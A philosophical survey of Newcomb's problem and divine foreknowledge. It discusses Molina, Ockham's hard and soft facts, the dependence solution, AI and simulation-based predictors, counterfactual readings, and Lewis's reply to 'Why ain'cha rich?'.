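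Adams had raised the more basic objection in 1977 that nothing seems to make these conditionals true. If nobody ever offers Jones the boxes, he never makes a choice that could make it true that he would take one. His character could make it true only if it settled what he would do, but Molina held that nothing settles a free choice in advance. Kuźniar (2024), in *Kompatybilizm teologiczny a problem Newcomba*, accepts that on this view of freedom, the most that can be true is that Jones could take one box or very probably would. Some of Molina's defenders answer that the conditionals are true and that nothing needs to make them so.

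Kuźniar concludes that if the objection succeeds, God did not know what the agent would choose, and she should take both boxes. The advice to take both boxes follows for a causal decision theorist, but not for an evidential one. A God who knew only what people would probably do might still predict nine in ten of them correctly. An agent who did not know her own tendencies would then have as much evidential reason to take one box as with any other 90% accurate predictor.

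### A supreme scientist and God

Kuźniar's main argument is that the rational choice depends on where the predictor's knowledge comes from. He imagines a supreme scientist who forecasts choices as astronomers forecast the positions of planets, using the laws of nature and earlier facts, including the state of the agent's nervous system. Suppose the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Kuźniar says that if she had taken only that box, the scientist would still have had the same evidence a year earlier and made the same forecast, this time wrongly. She would have left with nothing, so he concludes that she was right to take both.

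The comparison changes when the predictor is God, who cannot be wrong. If the agent had taken one box, God would have believed that she would, and the million would have been there. Kuźniar therefore recommends taking one box in this case. He would also recommend it if the predictor were a clairvoyant, whose beliefs are caused by the future choice, but he does not think God's knowledge works that way.

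He illustrates God's knowledge with Leibniz, who held that God surveys all possible worlds, creates the best one and so knows everything that happens in it. If the agent had chosen differently, God would have chosen to create a different world. But God's choice looks rather like a decree, since he selected the world in which the agent acts as she does. A perfect match between act and belief is not enough to show that the belief depends on the act. Even if everyone with the smoking gene smoked and nobody else did, abstaining would not remove the gene.

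The argument about the scientist also assumes that the agent could have chosen differently with exactly the same history and nervous system. If the past and the laws of nature together determine every choice, a different choice would have required a different past or different laws, and the scientist's evidence might have been different too.

### AI predictors that use data

The simplest way for an AI system to forecast someone's choice is to use data about other people. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, shows that such a predictor could create a real Newcomb's problem with present-day methods. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group. It is then right about 77% of one-boxers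 and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% threshold at which evidential decision theory starts to favor taking one box.

Such a predictor resembles Geach's God or Kuźniar's scientist. It relies on facts that existed before the agent chose, and Neal argues that she should take both boxes. In this example, one-boxers leave with about $770,000 on average and two-boxers with about $231,000, but only because most one-boxers belong to the smaller group, where everyone finds the million. In the larger group, 13.9% find it, whichever choice they make. Within each group, two-boxers get $1,000 more on average than one-boxers.

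Neal makes the point more starkly with an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor bases a single forecast for everyone on what most people choose. Either all players find the million or none do, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Yet a player who thinks she is typical will treat her choice as evidence of what the majority does, so evidential decision theory seems to tell her to take one box.

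These examples make two-boxing look more attractive, but they do not refute evidential decision theory. If the agent does not know which group she is in, her choice is evidence about her group. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends the theory, argues that learning her group would change the decision problem, so she could rationally take one box before learning it and both boxes afterward.

Neal discusses a story in which a game-show contestant knows enough to work out, before she chooses, that the opaque box is empty. The predictor has asked her only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. As in the tickle defense, her choice then adds no evidence about what is in the box, so evidential and causal decision theory agree that she should take both boxes.

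An AI system can also forecast a person's choice from their own record, such as their past purchases, messages or decisions. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had 40 participants answer several dozen questions about cooperating with another player, and then face a Newcomb's problem for small stakes. They falsely told the participants that a program had used the earlier answers to forecast each person's choice. The researchers later found a simple rule that would have correctly forecast the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. The rule would probably do worse on new people, because they chose it using the same 40 participants.

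A personal record shows what someone has done in similar situations, and so what she would probably do in a new one. Like population data, it is evidence about tendencies, so the two decision theories disagree about it too. Adams's objection leaves room for these weaker conditionals about what someone would probably do.

The other two theological cases have looser counterparts. A developer who trains an AI agent to take one box can forecast its choice from the training, somewhat as a God who predestines people can know what they will do. No AI system can see the future, but one could wait for the agent to choose and fill the box afterward. The box's contents would then depend on the choice, as God's knowledge does in Boethius's account, but the system would no longer be forecasting.

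### Running a copy of the agent

If the agent is a computer program, a predictor with access to the program can copy it, give the copy the same inputs and see what it does. This is the closest counterpart to middle knowledge, because the predictor can learn what the agent would do in a situation even if the agent never gets into it.

The objection that nothing makes such conditionals true is much weaker here. The program's instructions and the way the computer carries them out make it true that the program would take one box if it received a certain input. Anyone who has the program can check this by running it on that input.

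This does not answer the objection to Molina, which was about choices that nothing settles in advance. The objection also regains some force if the program uses random numbers that the predictor cannot reproduce, because there may then be only a probability that the program would take one box. An exact forecast also requires the copy to have the same surroundings as the original, which Neal thinks would be easy to arrange if those surroundings were artificial and cut off from the outside world.

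Copying a human would be far harder. Quantum physics rules out duplicating a person's exact physical state without disturbing it, though a less exact copy might be good enough to forecast a choice. Neal thinks a predictor could reach, say, 99.99% accuracy only by simulating the person's thoughts in detail.

In that case, he argues, even causal decision theory recommends taking one box. He assumes that a detailed enough simulation would be conscious and would have the same thoughts as the original. An agent facing the boxes then cannot tell which of the two she is. If she is the simulation, her choice settles whether the predictor puts the million in the real box:

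| | Effect on the original's winnings of taking one box instead of two |
|---|---|
| The agent is the original | $1,000 less |
| The agent is the simulation | $1,000,000 more |

If the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, taking one box is better by $499,500 on average. It is still better if her chance of being the simulation is anything above one in 1,001. If she thought that a predictor who used simulations would give her an even chance of being the simulated one, even a 1% suspicion that the predictor uses them would be enough to favor one box. David Lewis, who favored two-boxing, had described making a replica of someone as the best way to predict them. Neal finds it strange that Lewis did not consider that the person choosing might be the replica.

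The argument also assumes that a simulated agent would care about the original's winnings. If she would not care, she should choose as though she were the original, and causal decision theory again recommends both boxes. If simulations are not conscious, an agent who knows she is conscious also knows she is the original. Neal thinks she should then treat the forecast like one based on statistics.

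Neal leaves open whether an AI agent should choose as a human should, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one. But the calculation in the table does not seem to require consciousness. It applies to any program that aims to increase the original's winnings and cannot tell from its inputs whether it is the original or a copy.

This case does not fit neatly into Kuźniar's contrast between a scientist and God. A predictor that runs a copy is a kind of scientist, since it relies only on earlier facts. But if the program had been one that takes a single box, the copy would have done so too, so it is no longer obvious that the forecast would have stayed the same.

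Neal holds that causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version once the details are clear, but someone who rejects his argument about statistical predictors need not agree. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box in both his statistical version and his simulation version, so only causal decision theory's recommendation depends on which of the two applies.

### Are there two different games?

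Wolpert and Benford argue that the one-boxer and the two-boxer are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor controls how likely each forecast is given each choice, and the agent controls only how likely she is to make each choice. If the predictor is perfectly accurate, her best strategy is to take one box. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor controls how likely each forecast is, and the agent chooses independently of the forecast, so her best strategy is to take both boxes.

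Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the agent takes one box half the time and two boxes half the time, regardless of the forecast. The forecast will then match her choice only half the time, so the predictor cannot also be 90% accurate. They conclude that the paradox disappears once it is clear which game is being played. They add that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant and that the solution requires no controversial idea of causation.

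The proof is sound, but it does not describe what most two-boxers believe. Neal objects that the second game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can accept that the forecast and the choice are closely correlated and deny only that the choice affects the forecast. The correlation could be the same whether God sees the choice or decrees it, but a causal decision theorist would take one box in the first case and both in the second. Probabilities of forecasts and choices alone therefore cannot express the disagreement.

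Accuracy also matters more than Wolpert and Benford suggest. The two games are incompatible at almost any level of accuracy, but in the one-boxer's game, an agent should take both boxes if the predictor is right only half the time.

An agent may not know how her choice and the forecast are related. In *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a predictor that either decides before the agent chooses whether to fill the opaque box, or waits to see what she takes and then decides. A second, equally reliable forecaster tells her that either she will take both boxes and the predictor will decide afterward, or she will take only the opaque box and the predictor has already decided.

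A causal decision theorist has a reason to switch whichever choice she expects to make. If she expects to take both boxes, she should think her choice will affect the contents, which is a reason to take only one. If she expects to take one, she should think the contents are already settled, which is a reason to take both. An evidential decision theorist can just take one box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there, no matter when the predictor acts.

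## Can a choice made now make a difference to a past prediction?

The fatalist's argument relies on the claim that Jones can no longer do anything about what God believed eighty years ago. William of Ockham accepted that the past is fixed, but he thought that some past-tense statements are partly about the future and that the fixity of the past does not extend to them.

### Hard and soft facts

A hard fact is strictly about the past. A soft fact sounds as if it is about the past but is partly about the future. Pendergraft and Coates illustrate the difference with Magna Carta in *No (New) Troubles with Ockhamism*. It is a hard fact that King John signed it in 1215. It is also a fact that he signed it 794 years before Barack Obama's first inauguration. On January 1, 2009, the second fact was still soft, because the inauguration was 19 days away. If someone had postponed the inauguration until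 2010, the gap would have been 795 years, though nothing that happened in 1215 would have been different.

A fact can be soft even if nobody can do anything about it. For example, on the evening of January 20, 2009, it was a soft fact that Obama had been inaugurated before the next day's sunrise, but nobody had any power over the sunrise.

Plantinga applies the distinction to a man called Paul and his lawn. When Plantinga wrote in 1986, it was a hard fact that Paul had mowed in 1981. If Paul was going to mow in 1999, it was a soft fact that this had already been true eighty years earlier. Plantinga argues that God's beliefs about the mowing are soft too, provided that God could not have failed to know everything:

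1. If God believed eighty years ago that Paul would mow in 1999, it follows that Paul mows in 1999.
2. So "God believed that Paul would mow" is logically equivalent to "God believed that Paul would mow, and Paul will mow."
3. The longer statement is not strictly about the past, because its second half is about 1999.
4. If two statements are logically equivalent and one is not strictly about the past, neither is the other.
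5. So God's belief is not a hard fact.

The philosopher David Hunt objects that step 4 proves too much. Suppose that God necessarily decrees everything people do. "God decreed that Paul would mow" would then also be equivalent to a statement partly about 1999. The decree would therefore be a soft fact, and it would not threaten Paul's freedom. This result is a problem for Plantinga because he is defending a kind of freedom that determinism rules out.

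The distinction between hard and soft facts is also difficult to define in general. Under one obvious test, a fact about the past is soft if it entails something about the future. Fischer (1991), in *Snapshot Ockhamism*, explains why this makes every fact soft. If Jack sat down yesterday, it follows that he will not sit down for the first time tomorrow. One repair is to call a fact soft only if it entails that there will be a later time. Jack's sitting is then a hard fact, because the world could have ended just afterward, while God's belief about 1999 remains soft.

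Fischer objects to the repaired test with an example about the number of believers. Suppose that exactly two persons believed that Jones would mow: God and one human being. If Jones had refrained, God would not have believed it. Either there would have been fewer than two believers, or another human being would have believed it, making two human believers instead of one. On the repaired test, both the total number of believers and the number of human believers are hard facts. Jones therefore could not have refrained unless some hard fact had been different, even if God's belief is soft. Plantinga's argument avoids this problem because it relies on clear cases instead of a general test.

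### Power over the past without changing it

If Jones is free, Plantinga says, he has the power to refrain from mowing, and if he had refrained, God would never have believed that he would mow. This is counterfactual power over the past. (The conditional that describes it is a backtracking counterfactual, since it runs from a different act to a different past.) Two stronger powers are easy to confuse with it:

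- **Changing the past.** To do this, Jones would have to make a statement about a past date true until he acted and false afterward. Plantinga holds that not even God can do that. Nobody can change the future in this sense either. If Paul stays in a room that he could have left, he has not replaced a future in which he leaves with one in which he stays. He was going to stay all along.
- **Causing the past.** Plantinga does not claim that refraining would have caused God to hold a different belief. He claims only that God would have held one.

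Counterfactual power over the past extends further than Ockham might have liked. Suppose that a colony of ants moved into Paul's yard last Saturday, that mowing this afternoon would destroy it, and that God wants it to survive. Paul will not mow, but if he had been going to, God would have foreseen it and kept the ants away. Plantinga concludes that Paul can mow, and that if he did, the ants would never have moved in. Yet their arrival is about as hard a fact as there could be. Plantinga even thinks it possible, though very unlikely, that someone alive today could do something such that, if they did it, Abraham would never have existed.

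Plantinga therefore needs another account of how the past is fixed. On his final definition, a past fact is fixed if nothing that people can directly do, alone or together, would by itself guarantee that it was false. Paul's mowing the lawn would not guarantee that the ants had stayed away, because God would also have had to keep them away. But it would guarantee that God never believed Paul would leave the lawn alone. So God's belief is not fixed in this sense, but the ants' arrival is, even though Paul has counterfactual power over it.

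In *Book Symposium on "Our Fate"*, Fischer (2017) objects that the story assumes what it needs to prove. The fatalist's point is that Paul may be unable to mow, given what God already believes. Fischer compares him to a man chained to his bed by kidnappers. If the man were mowing, he would not be in chains, but this is no reason to think that he can mow. Thomas Flint replies that Plantinga only wants to show how someone who already believes in both foreknowledge and freedom can consistently keep believing in both. Fischer answers that nobody doubted this. Fischer seems right that the story should not persuade anyone undecided.

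### Can one state of mind be two different beliefs?

The signing of Magna Carta would have been the same event whether Obama's inauguration came 794 or 795 years later. In 1983, Fischer argued that God's belief could be soft in this way only if the same state of God's mind would be one belief if Jones mowed and a different belief, or none, if he didn't. That is hard to accept, because what someone believed eighty years ago seems to belong to the past as much as an explosion last week does.

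The idea that a predictor's state of mind would have been the same whatever the person was going to do is even harder to accept when the predictor acts on its beliefs. The same state of mind could not have led God to keep the ants away or let them in depending on what Paul was going to do. Newcomb's predictor likewise has to be in one state to fill the box and in another to leave it empty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Nelson (2024) replies on Ockham's behalf by separating the content of a belief from God's attitude toward it. The thought that Jones will mow is in God's mind however the future goes. Only whether God affirms or denies it depends on what Jones does, so the attitude is the soft part of the belief. But affirming something also seems to be a past state of mind, so Fischer could repeat his question about the attitude.

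David Widerker tried to refute Ockham without settling whether God's beliefs are soft. Suppose that Smith's puppy is asleep in Jones's long grass, and that God warns Smith because God foresees that Jones will mow. If Jones can refrain, he apparently has power over whether Smith heard a voice yesterday, which looks like a hard fact. Pendergraft and Coates reply that the warning and its effects are not the clear cases of hard facts that Widerker needs. His argument therefore does not avoid the dispute over God's beliefs.

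This reply is less attractive for Newcomb's problem, where the forecast determines how much money is in a box. Plantinga himself says that a fact about how much money was in the box eighty years ago is strictly about the past.

### A forecast that could have been wrong

Plantinga's argument that God's beliefs are soft facts starts from the premise that God could not have been mistaken. As he points out, if God knew everything but could have failed to, God's belief that Paul would mow would not entail that Paul mows, so there would be no reason to deny that the belief is a hard fact. Plantinga notes the irony that, from Ockham's point of view, divine foreknowledge threatens freedom only if God could have been less than omniscient.

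The same reasoning covers any predictor that can make mistakes. A forecast that a machine stored on Friday is a pattern in its memory and as much a part of the past as Friday's weather, so Ockham's answer does not apply to it.

But nobody needs Ockham's answer to defend their freedom against a fallible machine. Fischer discusses a thousand-year-old stone inscription that correctly states that Jones will mow. If Jones refrained, the same words could still have been on the stone, but they would have been false. A fallible forecast is like the inscription in this respect, so Jones does not need any power over the past to prove it wrong. God's belief is different because God could not have held it and been wrong.

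A predictor who could be wrong might still have been right if the agent had chosen differently. Plantinga suggests that he might know his wife so well that, if she had been going to do something else, he would have expected that instead. He also imagines a predictor called Michael, who could in principle be wrong but would have been right whichever choice the agent made. So a forecast can be a hard fact even if it would have been different had the agent chosen differently. Whether this is true of a particular machine depends on how it works, and a good record is not enough to establish it.

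### The dependence solution

A newer reply to fatalism focuses more on what explains past facts than on what they are about. Its supporters trace it to Origen's commentary on Paul's letter to the Romans, where he says that God foreknows an event because it is going to happen. Origen explained Jesus's prediction about Judas in the same way.

Trenton Merricks revived this idea in 2009. In *Foreknowledge and Freedom*, he discusses a parody of the fatalist's argument. Suppose Jones is about to sit down. In a thousand years it will be true that he sat at this time, and necessarily, if that will be true, he sits. Someone might add that Jones has no choice about what will be true in a thousand years, and conclude that he has no choice about sitting. This added premise assumes the conclusion, because what will be true about Jones depends on what he does. Merricks thinks arguments from what was true,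 or what God believed, a thousand years ago fail for essentially the same reason.

Law, in *Time Travel, Foreknowledge, and Dependence*, defines the kind of dependence involved. One fact is explanatorily dependent on another if it meets two conditions:

- If the second fact had not obtained, the first would not have obtained either.
- This is so because the second fact at least partly explains the first.

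The second condition is necessary because the first can hold in both directions. If Jones had not been going to mow, God would not have believed that he would, and if God had not believed it, Jones would not have mowed. But God held the belief because Jones was going to mow, and God's belief is not why Jones mows.

Dependence theorists conclude that we need not treat God's belief as fixed when we ask what else Jones could have done. Philip Swenson holds that only the part of the past that does not depend on the future is fixed. Law would altogether replace the principle that the past is fixed with the principle that whatever is independent of the act is fixed. The two principles give the same results in ordinary life, because nothing we do now helps to explain, for example, whether someone spilled the milk this morning.

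Fischer and Patrick Todd regard this as Ockham's solution under another name. Law is inclined to disagree, because he allows that even some hard facts may not be fixed. This gives him a simpler answer to the puppy case. God warned Smith because Jones was going to mow, so the warning need not be fixed, even if it is a hard fact.

Dependence theorists disagree about what kind of explanation is involved. Ryan Wasserman thinks causation is the best model, which would mean that Jones's mowing caused God's earlier belief. Merricks and Swenson seem to prefer a non-causal explanation.

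Fischer and Neal Tognazzini object that dependence alone does not show that Jones can do anything about God's belief. It shows this only if he can refrain from mowing, which is the point at issue. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and Dependence*, Taylor Cyr and Andrew Law defend the assumption that he can refrain. They add that giving God "a different past belief" means only that Jones could have done something such that God would never have held the actual belief, which requires no contradiction. The assumption seems fair, since the fatalist is the one trying to prove that Jones has only one option.

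### Punishment before the crime

In 2013, Todd challenged the dependence solution with a case of punishment in advance. Suppose that God foresaw what you will do tomorrow and punished you for it yesterday. You were punished because of what you will do, just as God holds his belief about your act because of what you will do. But surely you can do nothing now about yesterday's punishment, so it seems that you cannot avoid tomorrow's act. Todd sees no more reason to exempt God's belief from the fixity of the past than to exempt the punishment.

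Swenson and Law (2020, *The Dependence Response and Explanatory Loops*) both dispute this by appealing to time travel. If a traveler sets out tomorrow and arrives last week, her arrival depends on her setting out. Dependence theorists conclude that she is free to stay at home, and that if she did, she would never have arrived. Cyr, in *Dependence and the Freedom to Do Otherwise*, finds it hard to believe that she can still stay at home, given that she has already arrived.

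In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, David Hunt and Linda Zagzebski describe a bank alarm that sends its signal back in time, so the police are already on their way because a teller is about to press the button. Hunt and Zagzebski suggest that she could refrain from pressing it only if the system had malfunctioned, for example because a short circuit had set off the receiver at the police station. Since the way an infallible God forms beliefs cannot malfunction, it is even harder to see how anyone could refrain from an act that God already expects.

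A dependence theorist can answer that if the teller had not been going to press the button, the police would never have set out. Hunt and Zagzebski look for a situation in which the police are on their way and she refrains, which already treats the police's departure as fixed. The example therefore illustrates the disagreement without settling it.

### A time traveler who isn't nervous

Cyr helped to defend the dependence solution but later devised a case against it. In it, Artemis asks Bernie for the combination to the lock on his time machine. Bernie considers lying but tells her the truth. She uses the combination, travels back and watches from a distance as Bernie makes up his mind. Artemis knows what he will do because he told her younger self the truth, so her knowledge depends on his choice. According to the dependence theorist, her knowledge therefore doesn't prevent him from lying.

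Cyr thinks this is wrong. It matters a great deal to Artemis that Bernie tells the truth, so if he were able to lie, she ought to be at least a little worried. But she is calm, and rightly so, which Cyr takes as a sign that Bernie cannot lie. He also mentions the familiar puzzle of a man who travels back in time to kill himself as a baby. Many people think the man cannot succeed, even though his journey depends on his having survived.

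Law agrees that Artemis has nothing to worry about. He doesn't dismiss the case by saying that time travel is impossible, or that Artemis has arrived in a different branch of time, because dependence theorists use similar cases themselves. He also doesn't think she should be unsure just because nothing caused Bernie's choice. Suppose the chance that Bernie would tell the truth was 50%. People should normally match their confidence in an event to its known chance, but not if they have information about the outcome. Someone who has seen a fair coin land heads should be nearly certain that it did.

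Law argues that Cyr confuses what is open as far as Artemis knows with what is open to Bernie. Cyr's own comparison of watching Bernie a second time to playing back a recording supports this. Knowing how a recording ends keeps us from watching it nervously, but it does not show that the people in it had no alternative. In the case of the man who tries to kill his infant self, Law allows that a fact can depend on an act and still be fixed for some other reason.

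Against the fatalist, Zagzebski (2024) argues that no kind of necessity could belong to the past but not the future and also pass from every fact to whatever it entails. Some facts about the past entail facts about the future, so those future facts would be necessary too. Fabio Lampert (2025) argues that if the case for theological fatalism works, a parallel argument leads to an absurd conclusion, and that the weakest step in both is the transfer of necessity from a fact to what it entails.

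### Does a machine's forecast depend on the choice?

We can also apply Law's definition to predictors other than God. We ask whether the forecast would have been different if the agent had chosen differently and, if so, whether that is because her choice helps to explain the forecast.

A forecast can pass the first part of this test and fail the second. For example, low pressure on Monday might lead a meteorologist to predict rain for Tuesday, and then bring that rain. Perhaps if Tuesday had turned out dry, the pressure on Monday would have been higher and the forecast would have been different. But the low pressure explains both the forecast and the rain, and the rain doesn't explain the forecast.

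Most ways of forecasting a choice have the same structure:

| How the predictor forecasts | Would a different choice have meant a different forecast? | Does the choice help to explain the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the future choice | Yes, if its vision is working | Yes |
| Studies the agent's record or scans her brain | Perhaps | No, her earlier state helps to explain both |
| Uses data about other people | Probably not | No |
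| Runs a copy of the agent's program | Yes, if a different choice would have required a different program | No, the program explains both |

A machine that studies someone's record on Friday bases its forecast on the habits and inclinations she had by then. She may have had some control over them, for example by making a firm resolution on Thursday. In that case, the forecast depends on Thursday's resolution in the ordinary causal way, not on Saturday's choice. By the dependence theorists' own principle, she has to treat the forecast as fixed when she chooses on Saturday.

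Ockham's followers reach the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that the machine could have been wrong. The difference would matter if there were a crystal ball that really showed the future but failed one time in a hundred. By Plantinga's reasoning, its images would be hard facts because they could have been false. But whenever the ball worked, the image would be there because of the later choice, so Law would not have to treat it as fixed. Accuracy doesn't matter to a dependence theorist, whose test even a mediocre crystal ball would pass but a brain scanner that never made a mistake would fail.

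The fixed forecast does not itself make the agent less free. If her state on Friday and the laws of nature settled what she would do on Saturday, the usual problem of free will and determinism arises, but it would have arisen even if no machine had scanned her.

Todd similarly argues that if God's foreknowledge shows that people are not free, the earlier causes that allowed God to foresee their acts are most plausibly what makes them unfree. Fischer and Wasserman both replied in 2025 that if freedom is the ability to add to the actual past, it is unclear why only a cause could take it away. Their reply matters less for a fallible forecast, because an agent who proves the forecast wrong still adds to the actual past, which includes the forecast.

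The copied program is the hardest case to classify. The agent's choice on Saturday does not explain what her copy did on Friday, so the forecast fails Law's test. But the program is more than a trait that merely correlates with a certain choice, like membership in a group, because the copy went through the same reasoning that the agent will go through on Saturday. Functional decision theory treats the forecast and the choice as both depending on the result of that reasoning.

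## One box or two, and does an infallible predictor change the answer?

If the predictor is very good but could be wrong, Plantinga thinks neither side of Newcomb's problem has a conclusive argument. The two-boxer reasons that if there is $1,001,000 in the boxes, someone who took both would get all of it. But even if the money is there, it might not have been there had the agent been going to take both boxes. The one-boxer reasons that if the agent took both, the predictor would have expected it and left the opaque box empty. That is at best probable, and Plantinga asks how anyone could work out the probability from the predictor's record.

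If the predictor is God, however, he thinks the one-boxer wins outright.

### A deductive argument for one box

Craig takes the argument from Plantinga:

1. If the agent were to take both boxes, God would have believed that she would.
2. If the agent were to take both boxes and God had believed that she would, God would have left the opaque box empty.
3. So if the agent were to take both boxes, God would have left the opaque box empty.

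A parallel argument shows that if she took only the opaque box, God would have put the million in it. So she would get $1,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. Plantinga says that only people "whose intellects are clouded by unseemly greed" will resist.

Step 2 repeats the words "if the agent were to take both boxes" because counterfactuals do not always chain together. Suppose that if Ann's heating broke down, she would spend the evening at the library, and that if she spent the evening at the library, she would come home to a warm flat. It does not follow that if her heating broke down, she would come home to a warm flat. The second conditional would have to hold even on the assumption that the heating had broken down, and it does not, because the flat would then be cold. Step 2 of Plantinga's argument includes the corresponding assumption, so the argument is valid, and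 the dispute is about step 1.

An infallible God guarantees step 1, because there is no possible situation in which she takes both boxes and God expected otherwise. Plantinga points out that it is enough to assume something weaker, that God, like Plantinga's predictor Michael, would have been right whichever choice she made.

### Two readings of "if she had taken both"

Philosophers often evaluate a counterfactual by asking what happens in the possible world most like ours in which the "if" part is true. The answer depends on which similarities matter most, and ordinary language leaves this vague. David Lewis held that the standard reading keeps the past as nearly the same as possible. On this reading, if the agent takes both boxes and finds only $1,000, the opaque box would still have been empty had she taken it alone, and she would have left with nothing.

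Some counterfactuals seem to run backward in time. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about sleeping eight hours, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. If he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Lewis accepted that special contexts can call for this backward reading, but denied that Newcomb's problem is one of them.

Terence Horgan argued in 1981 for a backtracking reading, on which the most important similarity between possible worlds is the predictor's accuracy. If the agent takes one box, the closest world in which she takes both is one where the predictor expected this and left the opaque box empty. The past in that world is slightly different, but Horgan thought this mattered less than keeping the forecast correct.

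He also offered a reason for preferring his reading. Before the agent has any idea what she will choose, she is almost certain that the predictor is right this time, so she should ignore worlds in which it is wrong. He thought two-boxers had no comparable reason for preferring the standard reading. They could only repeat that she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque one contains, which is true only on the standard reading.

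Ellery Eells objected that Horgan's reason was circular too. To say that the agent's certainty is independent of her choice seems to mean that the predictor would have been right whatever she chose, which already assumes the backtracking reading. Horgan replied that he meant only that her certainty does not rest on any belief about what she will choose. Eells then proposed a reading of the counterfactual in which the closest world may differ from ours only in ways that the different choice would cause. This reading favors taking both boxes, but it builds causal decision theory into the meaning of the counterfactual.

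### A hopeless stalemate?

Horgan nevertheless later called the debate a "hopeless stalemate". His argument assumes that people should choose between the two readings for reasons that do not rely on counterfactuals. A two-boxer can consistently reject this assumption and say that the standard reading is right because the agent would get more by taking both boxes.

Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much. The dispute is about how to read counterfactuals, so it seems reasonable to ask for a reason that doesn't assume one reading. Craig also appeals to Horgan's example of a Newcomb problem in which taking both boxes leads to the agent's death. He argues that if rejecting Horgan's principle can be fatal, this suggests the principle is right.

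The fatal version raises the stakes, but it probably will not persuade a two-boxer. She will say that the predictor has already settled whether the agent dies, and that taking the extra $1,000 does not change this. Craig's point that a position can be consistent and still be false is stronger, but it applies equally to one-boxing.

Horgan's later view makes the stalemate less surprising. According to the publisher's summary of his *Essays on Paradoxes*, Newcomb's problem arises because the ordinary concept of practical rationality contains standards that can conflict. If so, each side is applying a standard that belongs to the concept.

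Hoefer and Viger (2019) try to break the deadlock in *The philosopher's paradox* by comparing a decision to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through after the ball has gone. They argue that a rational person's choice must cohere with her other mental states over time, and that these states link the choice to the forecast through a common cause. They conclude that the usual argument for two-boxing is mistaken. Causal decision theorists are unlikely to agree, because act and outcome also have a common cause in the smoking-gene example.

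Craig thinks the choice between the two readings matters only if the predictor could be wrong. If God is infallible, there is no possible world in which he expected one box and the agent takes both. So even on the standard reading, which holds as much of the past fixed as possible, God's belief would have been different if the agent had chosen differently.

### Ferejohn's table

Craig also supports one-boxing with a table proposed by John Ferejohn, which has one column for a correct forecast and one for a mistaken forecast. Neither act dominates in this table, so the agent has to compare expected values. If she is confident that the forecast is correct, she should take one box.

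The political scientist Steven Brams thought Ferejohn's table was appropriate only if the predictor has no control over whether it is right. As Craig understands him, such a predictor just happens to be right most of the time. A predictor that could control its accuracy would be more like an opponent in a game, and Nozick's original table would fit better. Brams saw no sign of such control in Nozick's story, so he preferred Ferejohn's table. Craig thinks it also suits God, who has true beliefs by nature and not by choice.

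But the table also depends on the forecast being about equally likely to be correct whichever act the agent chooses. Suppose that 90% of people take one box and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone. The predictor is then right 90% of the time, and using that figure in both rows gives an expected $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. In fact the million is always there, so one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000.

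Nozick's description rules out this lazy predictor, because earlier two-boxers found the opaque box empty. A two-boxer will still object that the columns depend causally on the choice.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers also have a blunter argument. If two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich?

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million by the time they chose. The predictor had reserved the riches for people it expected to choose irrationally. Lewis says it "pre-rewarded" them because "rewarded" would suggest that the irrational choice had brought in the money.

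He would have liked to go further and show that everyone must accept this reply. Whatever rationality is, it might seem that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich and leave the rational ones poor. Lewis found that a one-boxer can consistently deny it. Imagine that the predictor changes sides and leaves the million only for people it expects to act irrationally by the standard of evidential decision theory. That theory favors one box if taking it, compared with taking both, raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. There are three possibilities:

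- **It raises the probability by less than 0.001.** One-boxing is then irrational, so the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers. But in that case one-boxing raises the probability by almost 1.
- **It raises the probability by more than 0.001.** Two-boxing is then irrational, so the predictor leaves the million for two-boxers. But in that case one-boxing lowers the probability.
- **It raises the probability by exactly 0.001.** Neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. But in that case one-boxing does not raise the probability at all.

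All three are contradictory, so no such predictor can exist. If a reliable predictor announces that it will richly reward a choice, that choice becomes rational by the evidential standard. One-boxers can therefore go on treating their expected riches as evidence that they are right, and two-boxers can go on dismissing that evidence. Lewis regretfully called this a standoff.

*Richness and rationality* (2018) likewise argues that the taunt does not settle whether causal decision theory is correct. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* goes further in defending two-boxers, arguing that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they end up with. A one-boxer may leave with a million, but on the causal view she did nothing to create it.

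*Two-boxing is irrational* examines the two-boxer's aim. Someone who has decided to take both boxes expects to leave with $1,000. Wanting more than nothing can't justify her decision, because she would also expect to get more than nothing if she took one box. She wants to get more than she *would* get by taking one box. According to the paper, such an aim can justify an act only if it leads to another aim that one can state without a counterfactual.

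The paper's example is a businessman who wants to do better than his rival would have done. If he believes the rival would have made $1 million, he has to try to make more than that, which is an ordinary aim. The two-boxer has no ordinary aim that favors her choice. She might answer that she wants the visible $1,000 as well as whatever is in the other box, which seems ordinary enough. But a one-boxer will ask why she should care about having both if she expects to end up with less money.

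### Acts that extend the actual past

In 1994, John Martin Fischer tried to get around the stalemate by publishing an argument for two-boxing that does not depend on how one reads the counterfactuals. He later defended it in a reply to a critic. Fischer (2001) argues in *Newcomb's Problem* that people can do only what would extend the actual past. John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, so no one can now bring about a world in which he was not assassinated that year. Fischer adds that only reasons found in worlds the agent can bring about are relevant to her decision.

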